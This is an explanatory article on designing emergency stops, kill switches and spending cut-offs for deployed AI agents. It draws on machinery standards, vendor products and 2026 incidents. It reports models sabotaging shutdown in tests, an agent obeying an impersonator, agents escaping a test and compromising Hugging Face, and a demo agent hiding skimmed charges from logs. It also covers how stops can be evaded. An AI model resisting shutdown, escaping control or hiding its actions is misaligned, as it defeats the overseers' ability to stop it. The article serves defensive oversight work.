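# Scoped and global emergency stops for deployed AI agents

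## What stopping an AI agent means

An emergency stop for AI agents is a control that halts agents that are already running. An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with limited human involvement. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary chatbots by their access to tools such as code, file systems, browsers and outside services, which let an agent take actions that a chatbot could only describe.

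A company that runs AI agents for many customers can use a scoped stop or a global stop. A scoped stop halts the agents on part of the platform and leaves the rest running. A global stop, or platform-wide halt, stops every agent on the platform.

### A refund, step by step

Imagine a platform that runs customer-service agents for 40 online shops. Each shop is a tenant, a customer organisation whose data and agents the platform should keep separate from those of other tenants. One tenant, a shoe shop, has two workspaces, one for the warehouse team and one for customer service, each with its own agents and permissions. The customer-service workspace has a workflow for returns, a defined process that the shop runs many times a day. In this workflow, one agent reads the customer's message and looks up the order, a second decides on the refund and pays it, and a third writes the reply.

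When a customer asks for a $60 refund on a pair of boots, the refund agent begins a run, which is one execution of an agent on one task. Its toolset, the group of tools it can call, consists of the shop's order records and a payment company's refund service. The refund service accepts only requests with a valid credential, which is a password, key or token that lets the agent use the shop's account. The platform's staff set all this up through the control plane, the software that configures, starts, stops and authorises agents but does none of their work. The payment company and the company that supplies the AI model are both providers, meaning outside companies whose services the agents depend on.

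The run then goes as follows.

1. The program around the model sends it the customer's message, the order record and a description of each tool.
2. The model produces a few lines of text: the name of the refund tool, the order number, $60.
3. The program reads those lines and checks them against its rules. If the rules allow the refund, the program attaches the credential and sends the request to the payment company.
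4. The payment company checks the credential and moves the money.
5. The program records the result and passes it back to the model, which produces either another request or a closing note that ends the run.

Engineers call the program around the model the harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes it as the software layer between the model and its environment. The harness includes a permission model, which sorts actions into those the agent may take automatically, those that need approval and those it may not take. *When Agents Fail* (2026) uses separate symbols for the model's output and the executed action in its formal definitions. This distinction matters for the refund agent because the model only produces text, and no money moves until step 4.

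### Where a stop takes hold

Perez writes that a model that sets out to send an email "emits a request and nothing more." Everything after the request is conventional software, and conventional measures will stop it whatever the model produces. In the refund run, the program can refuse the request at step 3, which makes that step an enforcement point, the place in the software where a forbidden action fails regardless of the model's output. The platform can also revoke the credential before it expires, so that the payment company rejects the request at step 4. Or the payment company can close the shop's account without asking the platform.

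Telling the model to stop is a much weaker measure. Perez cites tests by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish their task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, which takes priority over user messages, made most models more likely to resist. The situations were contrived, and nobody knows the real-world rates, but even a low rate would be a reason to prefer a control that works without the model's cooperation. A model may also obey the wrong person. In another case Perez describes, an agent deleted its files and shut itself down because a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's told it to.

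All of this assumes that the agent cannot reach the controls. Perez makes that an explicit condition of any reliable stop, but it does not always hold. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test with reduced safeguards, about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and escaped to the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it from its own side, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI identified the agents as its own four days later. An outside service can therefore sometimes stop agents' actions against it when their operator has not.

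### How abruptly to stop

An operator who has decided to stop the refund agent still has to choose how abruptly to stop it and how widely the stop should apply. Designers of factory machinery have had to make both choices.

The reference on how abruptly a machine should stop is IEC 60204-1, *Safety of machinery* (2016), which covers the electrical equipment of machines and sorts stops into three categories. *Stop Categories*, a page in the robot maker Universal Robots' manual, applies them to a robot arm. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the arm to rest in an orderly way and then removes power. A category 2 stop brings the arm to rest and leaves the power on.

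For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to a machine's motor power is the ability to act, which requires a running program and a working credential.

| Category | On a machine | On the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut power at once | Kill the program mid-step and revoke the credential |
| 1 | Bring the machine to rest, then cut power | Start no new runs, finish the current step, record where it ended, then end the program and revoke the credential |
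| 2 | Bring the machine to rest and keep power on | Finish the current step, then wait, with program and credential still live |

Suppose a category 0 stop happens between steps 4 and 5. The payment company has sent the $60, but the shop's records still show an open claim, and a clerk who sees it may send the customer a voucher for the same boots. A category 1 stop leaves clean records, but it takes longer, allows at least one more action, and relies on the program to shut itself down, which is risky if the fault is in the program. A category 2 stop allows the quickest restart, but it leaves the credential active, so a thief who has copied it can keep using it while the agent is idle.

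That weakness has a parallel in the machinery rules. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor maker wenglor, reserves category 2 for changes of operating mode and rules it out for a shutdown in the event of danger. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the emergency-stop standard ISO 13850, likewise allows only categories 0 and 1, and designers choose between them based on a risk assessment. Under a similar rule for agents, operators would pause an agent whose behaviour looks odd, but revoke its credential if they suspected the credential had been stolen.

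A faster stop can be less safe, though. A two-legged robot that loses power falls over, so the robot in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) responds to a stop by standing still, with enough control left to keep its balance. The paper calls this only tentatively similar to category 1. In *ARC-2* (2026), a compliance proposal that considers robots moving patients, the system first switches to a mode with reduced capabilities and degraded but still defined safety margins. If it cannot hand over control in time, it makes a category 1 or category 2 stop, depending on the state of the task. A breach of a hard safety limit may call for category 0 whatever the robot is doing. Interrupting a software agent can also cause harm. An agent stopped halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave neither with a complete set.

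### How widely to stop

ISO 13850 describes the width of an emergency stop as its "span of control", the predetermined section of machinery that a given emergency stop device controls. By default the span is the whole machine. The standard makes an exception where stopping all the linked machinery could create additional hazards or affect production unnecessarily. For example, an oven on a production line might go on heating whatever a stopped conveyor has left inside it. In such cases a span may cover a section of a machine, an entire machine or a group of machines, and spans may overlap.

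The equivalent for agents is the scope of a stop, meaning the set of agents, runs, tools or customers that it covers. The scope can range from one run to the whole platform. How far ISO's default applies to agents depends on what counts as the machine. Forty shops whose agents never exchange work look more like 40 machines on the same electricity supply than like one machine, so the default stop would cover a single shop. But if all 40 shops' refund agents reach the payment company through one shared tool, a fault in that tool makes them a single machine for the purpose of stopping them, even if their data is separate.

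ISO also requires designers drawing the boundary to consider the physical layout, whether a person at the button can recognise the hazard, the safety implications for the production process, who is likely to be exposed, and any adjacent hazards. Where a machine has more than one span, each must be clearly defined and identifiable. Someone standing at a press can usually see what the red button governs, but someone looking at a console button marked "Stop refund agent" can't see whether it covers the shoe shop's agent or the refund agents of all 40 tenants, so the label has to specify which agents it stops.

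ISO also requires an emergency stop to be designed so that the decision to press it "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects", which is harder to achieve in software. The designer weighs those effects in advance by fixing what the button stops and how, so the operator only has to press it. If a platform offers its staff a choice of scopes, whoever is on duty has to do much of that weighing.

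How much a stop covers is independent of how abruptly it takes effect. An operator can kill a single run mid-step, or have every agent of all 40 tenants finish its current step and then pause.

### Containing an incident and repairing its cause

The blast radius of an incident is everything it has damaged or could still damage. If the shoe shop's refund agent starts paying customers who haven't returned anything, the blast radius includes the refunds already paid, the refunds that runs in progress are about to pay, and anything else the same cause could affect. An operator chooses the scope of a stop but has to find out the blast radius, usually while the incident is still happening.

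Designers can limit in advance how much damage an agent can do. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes nested layers of containment: a sandbox around the process, then isolation of its files, restrictions on its network access, limits on how often it can call outside services, and a cap on its budget. These limits hold even when each action looks safe by itself and only the combination does damage. Tighter containment also reduces what the agent can do. For example, a refund agent that can pay out only $500 a day cannot lose more than that in a day, but it also cannot serve a busy shop.

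Stopping the refund agent contains the incident by preventing further payouts, but it doesn't fix the cause. Someone may have edited the agent's instructions in the shop's workspace, or the tool that reads order records may have started reporting every parcel as returned. If the agent is restarted before someone finds and fixes the cause, the losses will resume. Recovering the money already paid is a separate task.

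Perez recounts a dispute of June 2026 that shows the same division between containment and repair. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, citing a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it had no narrower stop to use and withdrew both models from everyone, far more people than the order named. The withdrawal was containment, and the bypass still worked. The repair came when Anthropic trained a classifier, a filter on requests, that blocked the bypass. Access returned in stages, ending with a worldwide redeployment on July 1. Anthropic argued throughout that there was little to contain, because the bypass was narrow and already known, and nobody had shown any harm.

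A stop can also fail by coming too late. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a transit station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Perez describes riders passing him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. But pressing that button without cause can also injure riders.

The operator of the refund platform risks stopping too few agents, which lets the harm continue, or too many, which causes new harm. If the operator halts only the shoe shop's refund agent but the fault lies in the order-reading tool that all 40 tenants share, the other 39 shops keep paying refunds for goods that nobody has returned. If the operator halts all 40 tenants but the cause was one edited instruction at the shoe shop, the other 39 shops stop answering customers unnecessarily, some of their runs break off between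 a payment and its record, and any agent that was checking orders for fraud stops checking. The two faults may look identical from the console in the first minutes.

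## The levels at which a stop can apply

An operator may have several choices between stopping the shoe shop's refund agent and stopping the agents of all 40 tenants. Each depends on an identifier, a label that lets software tell requests apart. Fairvisor's *Kill Switches*, the manual for a product that filters requests on their way to a service, describes rules in which the operator names a field and the exact value to block, such as the tenant field and one tenant's name. The software checks every incoming request against that value before it applies any other rule, and refuses those that match. A stop for one run or one tool can work the same way with a different field. The match is case-sensitive, so a rule with a capitalization error will not block the intended requests.

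### From one request to the whole platform

The table shows how nine levels apply to the refund platform, assuming that every agent call passes through an enforcement point that can read the identifier.

| Level | Identifier | What the stop refuses | What keeps running | Incident it fits | Incident it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Request ID | One call to a tool or model | The rest of the run | A $6,000 refund on $60 boots | The agent's second attempt at the same refund |
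| Run | Run ID | All further calls in that run | The agent's other runs | A customer's message that tricks the agent | The same trick in another customer's message |
| Agent | Agent ID | All calls by that agent | The workflow's other agents | A bad edit to the refund agent's instructions | The same bad edit in a second agent |
| Workflow | Workflow ID | All calls in runs of the returns process | The shop's other workflows | Two agents that each pay the same claim | The refund agent's mistakes in a different workflow |
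| Toolset | Tool or toolset ID | All calls to the refund service | Order lookups and replies | A fault in the refund tool | Vouchers that the agent emails instead |
| Workspace | Workspace ID | All calls by the customer-service team's agents | The warehouse team's agents | An intruder in a customer-service manager's account | A stolen credential that the warehouse agents also use |
| Tenant | Tenant ID | All calls by the shoe shop's agents | The other 39 shops | An intruder in the shop's administrator account | A fault in an order-reading tool that all the shops share |
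| Model or provider | Model name and version, or provider name | All calls to that model or provider | Agents that use other models or providers | A model update that makes agents accept false claims | A faulty tool that agents on every model use |
| Whole platform | None | All calls by all agents | The control plane, logs and outside services | Wrong refunds at many shops with no known cause | A thief who uses a copied credential from another computer |

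A person can rarely stop a single request, because a call to a refund service, for example, may take less than a second. At that level, the stop has to be either a rule that software applies automatically or a requirement that someone approve every payment above a certain sum.

Many products have a stop for a "session", which can be close to a run or much wider. MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, uses the word for a single conversation. In Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor*, part of a toolkit for developers, a session is a shared space that holds up to ten agents by default and up to 1,000 if the developer allows it, so ending one could stop many agents at once.

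An agent's identifier can be ambiguous too. If the platform's staff designed one refund agent and gave each shop a copy, "the refund agent" could mean the shoe shop's copy or the design that all 40 copies share. If an operator blocks only one copy because of a fault in the design, the other 39 faulty copies keep running.

A workflow stop is useful when no single agent is at fault, or when an agent works well in other workflows. For example, if the agent that writes replies about returns also answers questions about late deliveries, stopping the returns workflow lets it keep answering those questions. Waxell's *Kill Switch (Circuit Breaker) Policy* describes an automatic workflow stop, in which a workflow is suspended for 30 minutes after its error rate reaches 83%, above the limit of 50%.

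At the toolset level, MintMCP's *Operational controls* describes a gateway between agents and the tools they call. When an administrator disables a tool there, the gateway removes it from the list that agents receive and blocks any call to it. The agents keep their other tools. This suits a refund agent that is making faulty payments but still looking up orders correctly, provided it has no other way to give money away.

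A global stop is the only one in the table that needs no identifier, so it works even when the platform's records are incomplete, when an intruder has falsified them, or when nobody yet knows which agents are at fault. It still acts only within the platform, so it can't recall a payment that the payment company has already accepted.

### Levels that cross

Requests, runs, workspaces and tenants each sit inside the next level up, with the platform containing them all, but toolsets and models are shared across customers. Suppose each of the 40 shops uses the same five tools, for order lookups, refunds, email, stock and fraud checks. That makes 200 shop-tool pairs. Stopping the shoe shop blocks five pairs. Disabling the refund tool for all shops blocks 40, and disabling it for the shoe shop alone blocks one.

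Stopping the refund tool across all tenants removes one function from every shop. The shops' agents can still answer messages and look up orders, but they can't pay refunds. Stopping the shoe shop removes everything its agents do but affects only that shop. Counting the combinations of shop and function that each stop disables doesn't settle which does less harm, because forty shops that pay refunds a day late may suffer less than one shop whose customer service stops during a sale.

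To stop only one tenant's use of one tool, software has to find both identifiers on the same request. Fairvisor's rules allow this kind of combination by letting the operator specify a tenant's name and a route, the path of the service a request is trying to reach. A platform that records the tenant in one system and the tool in another may be able to stop either one entirely, but not just that tenant's use of that tool.

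The meaning of "global stop" depends on who is using the term. MintMCP's gateway kill switch blocks every tool call in one customer organisation, whether a person or an agent makes it, and leaves other organisations on the same service untouched. The customer's administrator would call that a global stop, but for MintMCP's staff it covers only one tenant. The administration screens and logs stay up, so the customer can investigate and turn traffic back on. In an incident that involves a shop, its agent platform and a software supplier, whoever asks for a global stop has to say whose platform they mean.

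### What current products offer

MuleSoft's announcement of its Agent Kill Switch lists four scopes: a request, a session, an agent instance and a tenant. Another MuleSoft article describes a choice between a soft stop, which lets work in progress finish, and a hard stop. The soft stop resembles a category 1 stop on a machine.

The product's instructions cover less than the announcement. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* explains only how to stop an agent by its identity.

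1. The agent's calls to its AI model go through a model proxy, an intermediary that checks each call and passes it on.
2. Each call carries a signed token that names the agent and the person it acts for.
3. The administrator tells the proxy which part of the token holds the agent's identifier.
4. When someone quarantines the agent, the proxy refuses calls from that identifier.

On the refund platform, this would cut the agent off from its model, so the program would receive no new text to turn into payments. A payment request it had already sent would still go through.

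The quarantine's coverage depends on how carefully the customer sets it up. According to the instructions, the feature works only on gateways that customers manage themselves, and the block reaches only proxies where an administrator has applied the kill-switch policy, one at a time. An agent with a route through an unprotected proxy could continue operating. The announcement, by contrast, promises a block across every model proxy at once. MuleSoft has a separate policy for stopping individual tools, which its *Omni Gateway Agent Policies* describes as a set of allow and block rules.

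Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is code that developers build into their own systems, and its kill switch is part of a component still in public preview. In Microsoft's *Tutorial 14 — Kill Switch & Rate Limiting*, a stop is a command that specifies an agent, a session and one of six reasons, such as a person's decision or an attempt to act above the agent's privilege level. The toolkit keeps a history of stops and rolls back unfinished steps. In the tutorial's example, the command stops an agent partway through releasing new software and reverses the three steps in progress.

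Rolling back a refund would be harder. The developer has to supply an undo action for each step, and none can guarantee that a customer returns the money. Microsoft's overview of the component also describes handing unfinished steps to a substitute agent, but the tutorial says the preview version always rolls back instead. The command also has no field for a tenant or a tool, so a developer who wanted to stop the whole shoe shop would have to look up each of its agents and sessions and stop them one by one, or write code that does so.

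Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes how an administrator can use Entra, the company's identity service, to disable a single agent's identity or a blueprint, the template used to create agent identities. The administrator can also block all agent identities in the organisation from obtaining tokens. Blocking agents completely requires three policies, because an agent can act under its own identity or through a user account, and people can also sign in to agents and set them to work.

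Stopping a single agent also takes several steps with the identity company Okta, which tells administrators to manually disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that authorises it. This prevents the agent from getting new tokens, but what happens to tokens it already holds depends on enforcement. If other applications rely on the same server, disabling it will affect them as well.

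Some advertised stops are weaker than their names suggest. Cohorte AI's *Kill Switches* documents an open-source monitoring tool with stops for an agent, a session or all agents, and recommends stopping one agent over stopping them all. While an agent is under a stop, the tool discards the events that the agent's program reports and returns its usual empty response. By that description, the agent would keep working, with no record of its actions in the tool, unless its program also checked the tool for a stop and obeyed it.

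ServiceNow, which sells software for running company workflows, makes one of the broadest claims about stopping agents. *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that at the company's May 2026 conference, its chief executive promised a single action that could stop any agent anywhere in a business. On stage, a colleague simulated an attack in which an agent received a hidden instruction to charge $1 for shipping and keep the change out of the logs. Pressing one button revoked the agent's permissions and opened a security incident. The product had already catalogued that agent, and one that a team had set up without telling anyone would be a harder test.

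### How common narrow stops are

MuleSoft, which sells a competing product, writes that most platforms can only shut down the whole runtime, the environment in which many agents run side by side, and so take healthy agents offline with the faulty one. Independent research gives this claim some support. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) reviewed 30 prominent agents on the market at the end of 2025 and found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of them. Four had no documented way to do so even though they could act autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On an unspecified number of enterprise platforms, the only choices were to stop all agents or to withdraw the deployment.

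HubSpot Breeze agents require approval for actions by default, but a customer can have them start automatically when data changes and run in the background without approval. A missing stop matters here because nobody may be watching when such an agent goes wrong, and whoever notices later will need to know where the stop is.

These figures describe documentation. Staufer and colleagues read public material and explored some products through accounts and demonstrations, but did not test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Some agents may therefore have undocumented stops, though these would be little help in an emergency because staff can't use a control they have never heard of. The possibility that documented stops may fail is more worrying for the 20 agents that seem well covered, because the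 Index can't show how many of those stops work.

### No narrower than the records

A stop can only be as narrow as the distinctions the system records. If refund requests from all 40 shops reach the payment company under one credential, with nothing to show which shop sent them, the payment company can refuse all of them or none. The platform would have to start labelling each request by shop, preferably before an incident, because a better console could not supply the missing information.

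The rate limiter in Microsoft's toolkit restricts how many requests an agent may send. It reads the agent's identity from a field in the request and, by default, treats all requests without that field as coming from a single agent called "anonymous". A limit on "anonymous" therefore slows every agent whose requests lack the field, including those that are working properly.

Gaps in the records can also make a stop narrower than the operator believes. Some agents from earlier versions of Microsoft's tools have no agent identity and appear in Entra as ordinary applications, so a block on all agent identities would not affect them. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, has a command that quarantines a single agent. Microsoft warns that if the command is used on an older "classic" chatbot, the system reports success but the chatbot stays available. Microsoft also notes that,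 for agents from SharePoint or Microsoft Foundry, the block button in the Microsoft 365 administration centre affects only their availability in Copilot Chat.

An identifier also has to be trustworthy. If an agent's program writes its own name on each request, a faulty or hostile program could write another agent's name and evade the block. To prevent this, MuleSoft's design has the customer's identity system issue the token and the proxy verify it before reading the name. Microsoft cautions that a ban on agent identities may push teams to build agents under generic application identities, which makes them harder to find the next time.

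### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, after the US order to bar foreign nationals, because it lacked an identifier for them. The two share one underlying model. Anthropic had released both on June 9, Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order was a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access either model. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

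The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Its other models stayed available.

The information an online service usually holds would not have separated the people the order covered from those it did not. A network address gives a rough location, but the order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and did not cover Americans abroad. A company's account shows who pays but gives little indication of the nationality of the employee using it. An agent's request may identify its sender only by the company's key. Every request includes the model's name, however, so Anthropic could act on that immediately. Anthropic said the recall affected a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

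Software developer Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, recorded the cut-off from the customer's side with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model still answered at 9:57 p.m. Eastern time and failed at 9:59, more than four and a half hours after the order arrived. Users received an error message with instructions to switch to Claude Opus 4.8. The log covers one person's access, and other customers may have lost theirs earlier or later. On a platform whose agents depended on Fable 5, every tenant's agents on that model would fail until someone chose another model, while agents on Opus 4.8 continued as before.

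Access came back in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Unavailable to everyone | Unavailable to everyone |
| June 26 | Still unavailable | Government approval for a list of organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees |
| June 30 | End of export controls | End of export controls, with access already back for a set of US organisations |
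| July 1 | Available worldwide on Anthropic's own services | Access back, according to Anthropic |
| Soon after July 1 | Available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services | |

The final row is based on *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a news account of the dispute. Different channels regained access to the same model at different times, even after the legal barrier was gone.

The June 26 approval used a boundary that Anthropic could apply. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which named the approved organisations in an annex and covered their foreign employees. Anthropic no longer had to check the nationality of users at those organisations, only which organisation they belonged to, and Mythos 5 had gone to selected partners from the start. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to change the list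 at any time, so Anthropic also had to be able to remove one organisation without affecting the others' access.

Fable 5 returned to service with a stop that applies to individual requests. Anthropic trained a classifier to fix the bypass and reports that it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When a request is blocked, the user is notified and the request goes to Opus 4.8. The classifier sorts requests by content, so it doesn't need to identify the user. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding than the earlier filter did, so even this narrower stop interrupts some users' work.

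It is disputed whether the model-level stop contained much. Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in the report behind the order and found that all of them, including its own smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If that is right, the same ability remained available elsewhere after the withdrawal, including in the Anthropic models that stayed online. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. Axios reports that the administration's position was that Amazon had raised concerns about the bypass and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

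In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would have allowed a narrower stop in June, but they would also require a company to collect identity documents from people who only want to use a chatbot, and to protect those documents from theft, to prepare for an order that may never come. The refund platform's choice is easier because it already knows the shop, workflow, tool and model when it makes each call, so labeling the call with all of them takes little extra work.

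## Spending limits and automatic cut-offs

A spending limit can stop an agent before anyone notices a problem, whereas an operator can block a shop, a tool or a model only after someone does. If the shoe shop's refund agent may spend $1 per run on model calls, the run ends at $1 without anyone having to work out whether the cause is a garbled order record, a bad instruction or an intruder.

A typical overrun is a retry loop. The order-reading tool returns garbled text, and the model requests the same order again. Providers charge by the token, which here means a fragment of text, not the signed token that identifies an agent. The agent's program usually resends the whole conversation with each call, so each retry costs more than the last.

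*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed reports of overruns from the public issue trackers of agent software. One user spent $235 in four days, and another lost about $2,150. Khan found no case in which a limit prevented the overrun before a user had paid, but people rarely file a report when a limit works. The reports show that overruns recur across many projects, but they don't show how common overruns are.

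### Checking before the call

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends enforcing budgets with checks before each call, "not alerts after the fact". AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* also places these checks outside the agent's own loop, so that a manipulated prompt can't bypass them.

*Budgets, Rate Limits*, the manual for LiteLLM, a gateway that relays calls to AI models, describes the procedure. Suppose the refund run has spent $0.80 of its $1 budget, and the provider charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

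1. The gateway estimates the most that the next call could cost. A prompt of 20,000 tokens costs $0.06. The length of the answer is unknown, but the request limits it to 4,000 tokens, which would cost another $0.06. The maximum is $0.12.
2. The gateway compares $0.12 with the $0.20 left in the budget. If the call didn't fit, the gateway would refuse it without contacting the provider.
3. The gateway reserves the $0.12, which leaves $0.08 for any other call in the same run.
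4. The gateway sends the call.
5. The answer turns out to be 1,000 tokens long, so the call cost $0.075. The gateway replaces the reservation with that figure, and $0.125 remains.

The reservation matters when several agents share a budget. Without it, two agents could each check a $0.12 call against the same $0.20, and both calls would go ahead. Khan reproduced this error with an unprotected shared counter, which overshot its limit in all 30 trials. The counter never overshot when a lock let only one agent update it at a time.

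If the connection drops after step 4, the call's cost may be unknown. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, charges the full reserved amount in that case unless a better measurement is available.

The method depends on an accurate cost estimate. If the estimate is too low, calls can exceed the limit, and if it is too high, the gateway refuses calls that the budget could have covered. Khan's default estimator reserved four to six times the actual cost. A more exact count came close to the actual cost but added roughly one to two seconds per call. Costs are harder to estimate for models that reason before they answer, because providers also bill for hidden reasoning that the output limit may not cover. LiteLLM can't estimate the cost of a batch job in advance, because the request contains only a reference to a file of prompts.

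### Alerts after the money is spent

In May 2026, someone gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline to scan DN42, a network run by hobbyists. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a first-hand account of the incident. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent rented five large servers for a job that the hobbyists estimated would fit on one costing $5 a month. The agent then repeated its set-up instructions several times and duplicated everything. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

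An AWS budget alert could easily have come too late, because AWS typically updates its budget data every 8 to 12 hours. Customers can attach automatic actions to a budget, such as stopping servers, but those actions rely on the same delayed data. The record of a server launch appears within minutes, so InfoQ recommends alerts on launches. It also recommends a rule that forbids agents from renting expensive types of server. A limit on model tokens would not have helped, because the money went on servers.

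A prompt alert can fail too, if it triggers no response. On July 16, 2026, a configuration change at AWS corrupted the data it uses to calculate charges, and some customers saw estimated bills in the trillions of dollars. *AWS's own alarms saw the problem coming, and still didn't stop it* (Heaton, 2026) reports that AWS's alarms detected the fault within eight minutes but didn't halt the calculation or alert the engineers. AWS began investigating about four and a half hours later, after customers complained. The wrong estimates kept appearing for nearly 34 hours.

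### Budgets inside budgets

Budgets can apply to a run, an agent, a tenant and the platform at the same time. The refund platform might allow $1 per run, $50 a day per agent, $200 a day per shop and $5,000 a day overall. *Agent libOS* charges each cost to the process that incurred it and to every process above it. A platform can likewise count each call against all four budgets and allow it only if it fits within them all. The per-run limit catches a single loop quickly, while the daily limits catch a fault that wastes a little in each of many runs.

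The platform's budget acts as an automatic global stop, and it can trigger when nothing is wrong. The 40 shops' individual limits of $200 add up to $8,000, so on a busy day the platform's $5,000 limit could halt shops that are all within their own budgets. If the shops had no limits of their own, one runaway shop could spend the entire $5,000 and stop the other 39.

A run's budget works only if all the agents in the run share one count of spending. Microsoft discovered this while testing TokenOps, a system for controlling the cost of agent runs. The test ran a research agent and a summarizing agent in separate processes, with a $2 budget for the whole run. Each process kept its own count, so together the agents could spend $4 and still pass every check. Microsoft fixed the bug by moving the count into a single ledger that both agents read and update.

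Some configurations can also quietly disable a budget. Without a database, the LiteLLM gateway logs one warning at startup and then does not enforce the overall budget. If a person's key belongs to a team, the gateway applies the team's budgets but not the person's own.

### Responses short of a halt

TokenOps can respond to a run's spending in two ways, which Microsoft calls STEER and HALT. When a run reaches about 80% of its budget, TokenOps steers it by changing the next call so that the run can continue. For example, it may switch to a cheaper model, shorten the prompt or tell the agent to answer with what it already has. If the next call might not fit in the remaining budget, TokenOps reduces the answer's maximum length or halts the run. After a halt, it refuses every later call in that run until an operator resumes it. Microsoft tries steering first because stopping a run that was working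 properly is itself an outage.

Microsoft compared runs with and without these controls in 27 trials. With the controls, the average cost per run fell from $0.068 to $0.014, and the share of runs that finished within the cap rose from 67% to 96%. The trials were few and cheap, and a run can finish within the cap and still give a wrong answer. A cheaper model might save the shoe shop a few cents but approve a $60 refund that the better model would have refused.

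AWS recommends slowing agents down as a daily budget runs low, and reserving cut-offs for individual runaway sessions. This allows ordinary heavy traffic to continue, but a runaway agent that is only slowed down will keep wasting money at a lower rate.

A platform can also require a person's approval, a step between slowing an agent and halting it. AWS asks for approval before a change that would make an agent much more expensive, such as a new tool or a costlier model. *Algorithmic Circuit Breakers* (Ugbomeh, 2026) gives the program three options before each tool call: allow it, pause for approval or halt. If nobody is on duty to give approval, a pause has the same effect as a halt.

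### Why spending overshoots the limit

A platform with many agents usually runs them on several servers, and each server needs data on what the others have spent. If that data arrives late, the agents keep spending after the budget has run out.

Suppose 200 agents work in parallel, each with a $0.50 call in progress, and each call takes ten seconds. Together they finish 20 calls and spend $10 every second. The shared counter lags 30 seconds behind, and the platform reserves nothing in advance. When real spending reaches the limit, the counter is still $300 short of it, so the servers keep admitting calls for another 30 seconds. When they start refusing new calls, 200 calls are in progress, and the provider will finish them and bill for them.

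> overshoot = spending rate × delay + calls in progress × cost per call
> = $10 × 30 + 200 × $0.50 = $400

The dollar amount of the overshoot does not depend on the size of the budget. An overshoot of $400 is 80% of a $500 budget but less than 1% of a $50,000 budget. A small budget for a large group of fast agents therefore gives little protection unless the system counts spending almost immediately.

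Cloud companies' own limits can lag much further. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) reports a delay of about ten minutes for the spending caps on Google's Gemini models, and customers pay for whatever they use in that time. The same 200 agents would overspend by about $6,100, or about $432,000 if updates were 12 hours apart. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* advises customers to set the cap slightly below their true limit, and the formula can be used to calculate how far below.

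Reserving the cost of each call removes the $100 from the example, because the count then includes calls in progress. Removing the other $300 requires strict checking, in which every call checks the shared counter before it goes ahead. The budgeting tool shekel does this in one indivisible step that either charges the call to the budget or rejects it, so two servers can't both spend the last dollar.

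Strict checking adds a network round trip to every call. To avoid that delay, TokenOps by default checks a local copy of the count and sends the actual cost to the shared ledger just after the call. This saves the 200 agents very little time, since a ten-millisecond check would lengthen a ten-second call by only 0.1%. It saves more when an agent makes thousands of quick, cheap tool calls. Under heavy traffic, LiteLLM combines queued updates, which can delay them slightly at a time when agents may be spending fastest.

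A platform can avoid both problems by dividing the budget in advance. Khan's software lets an agent split its budget among the agents it delegates to, in shares that add up to the original amount. No agent can spend more than its share, but one may run out while another has money left.

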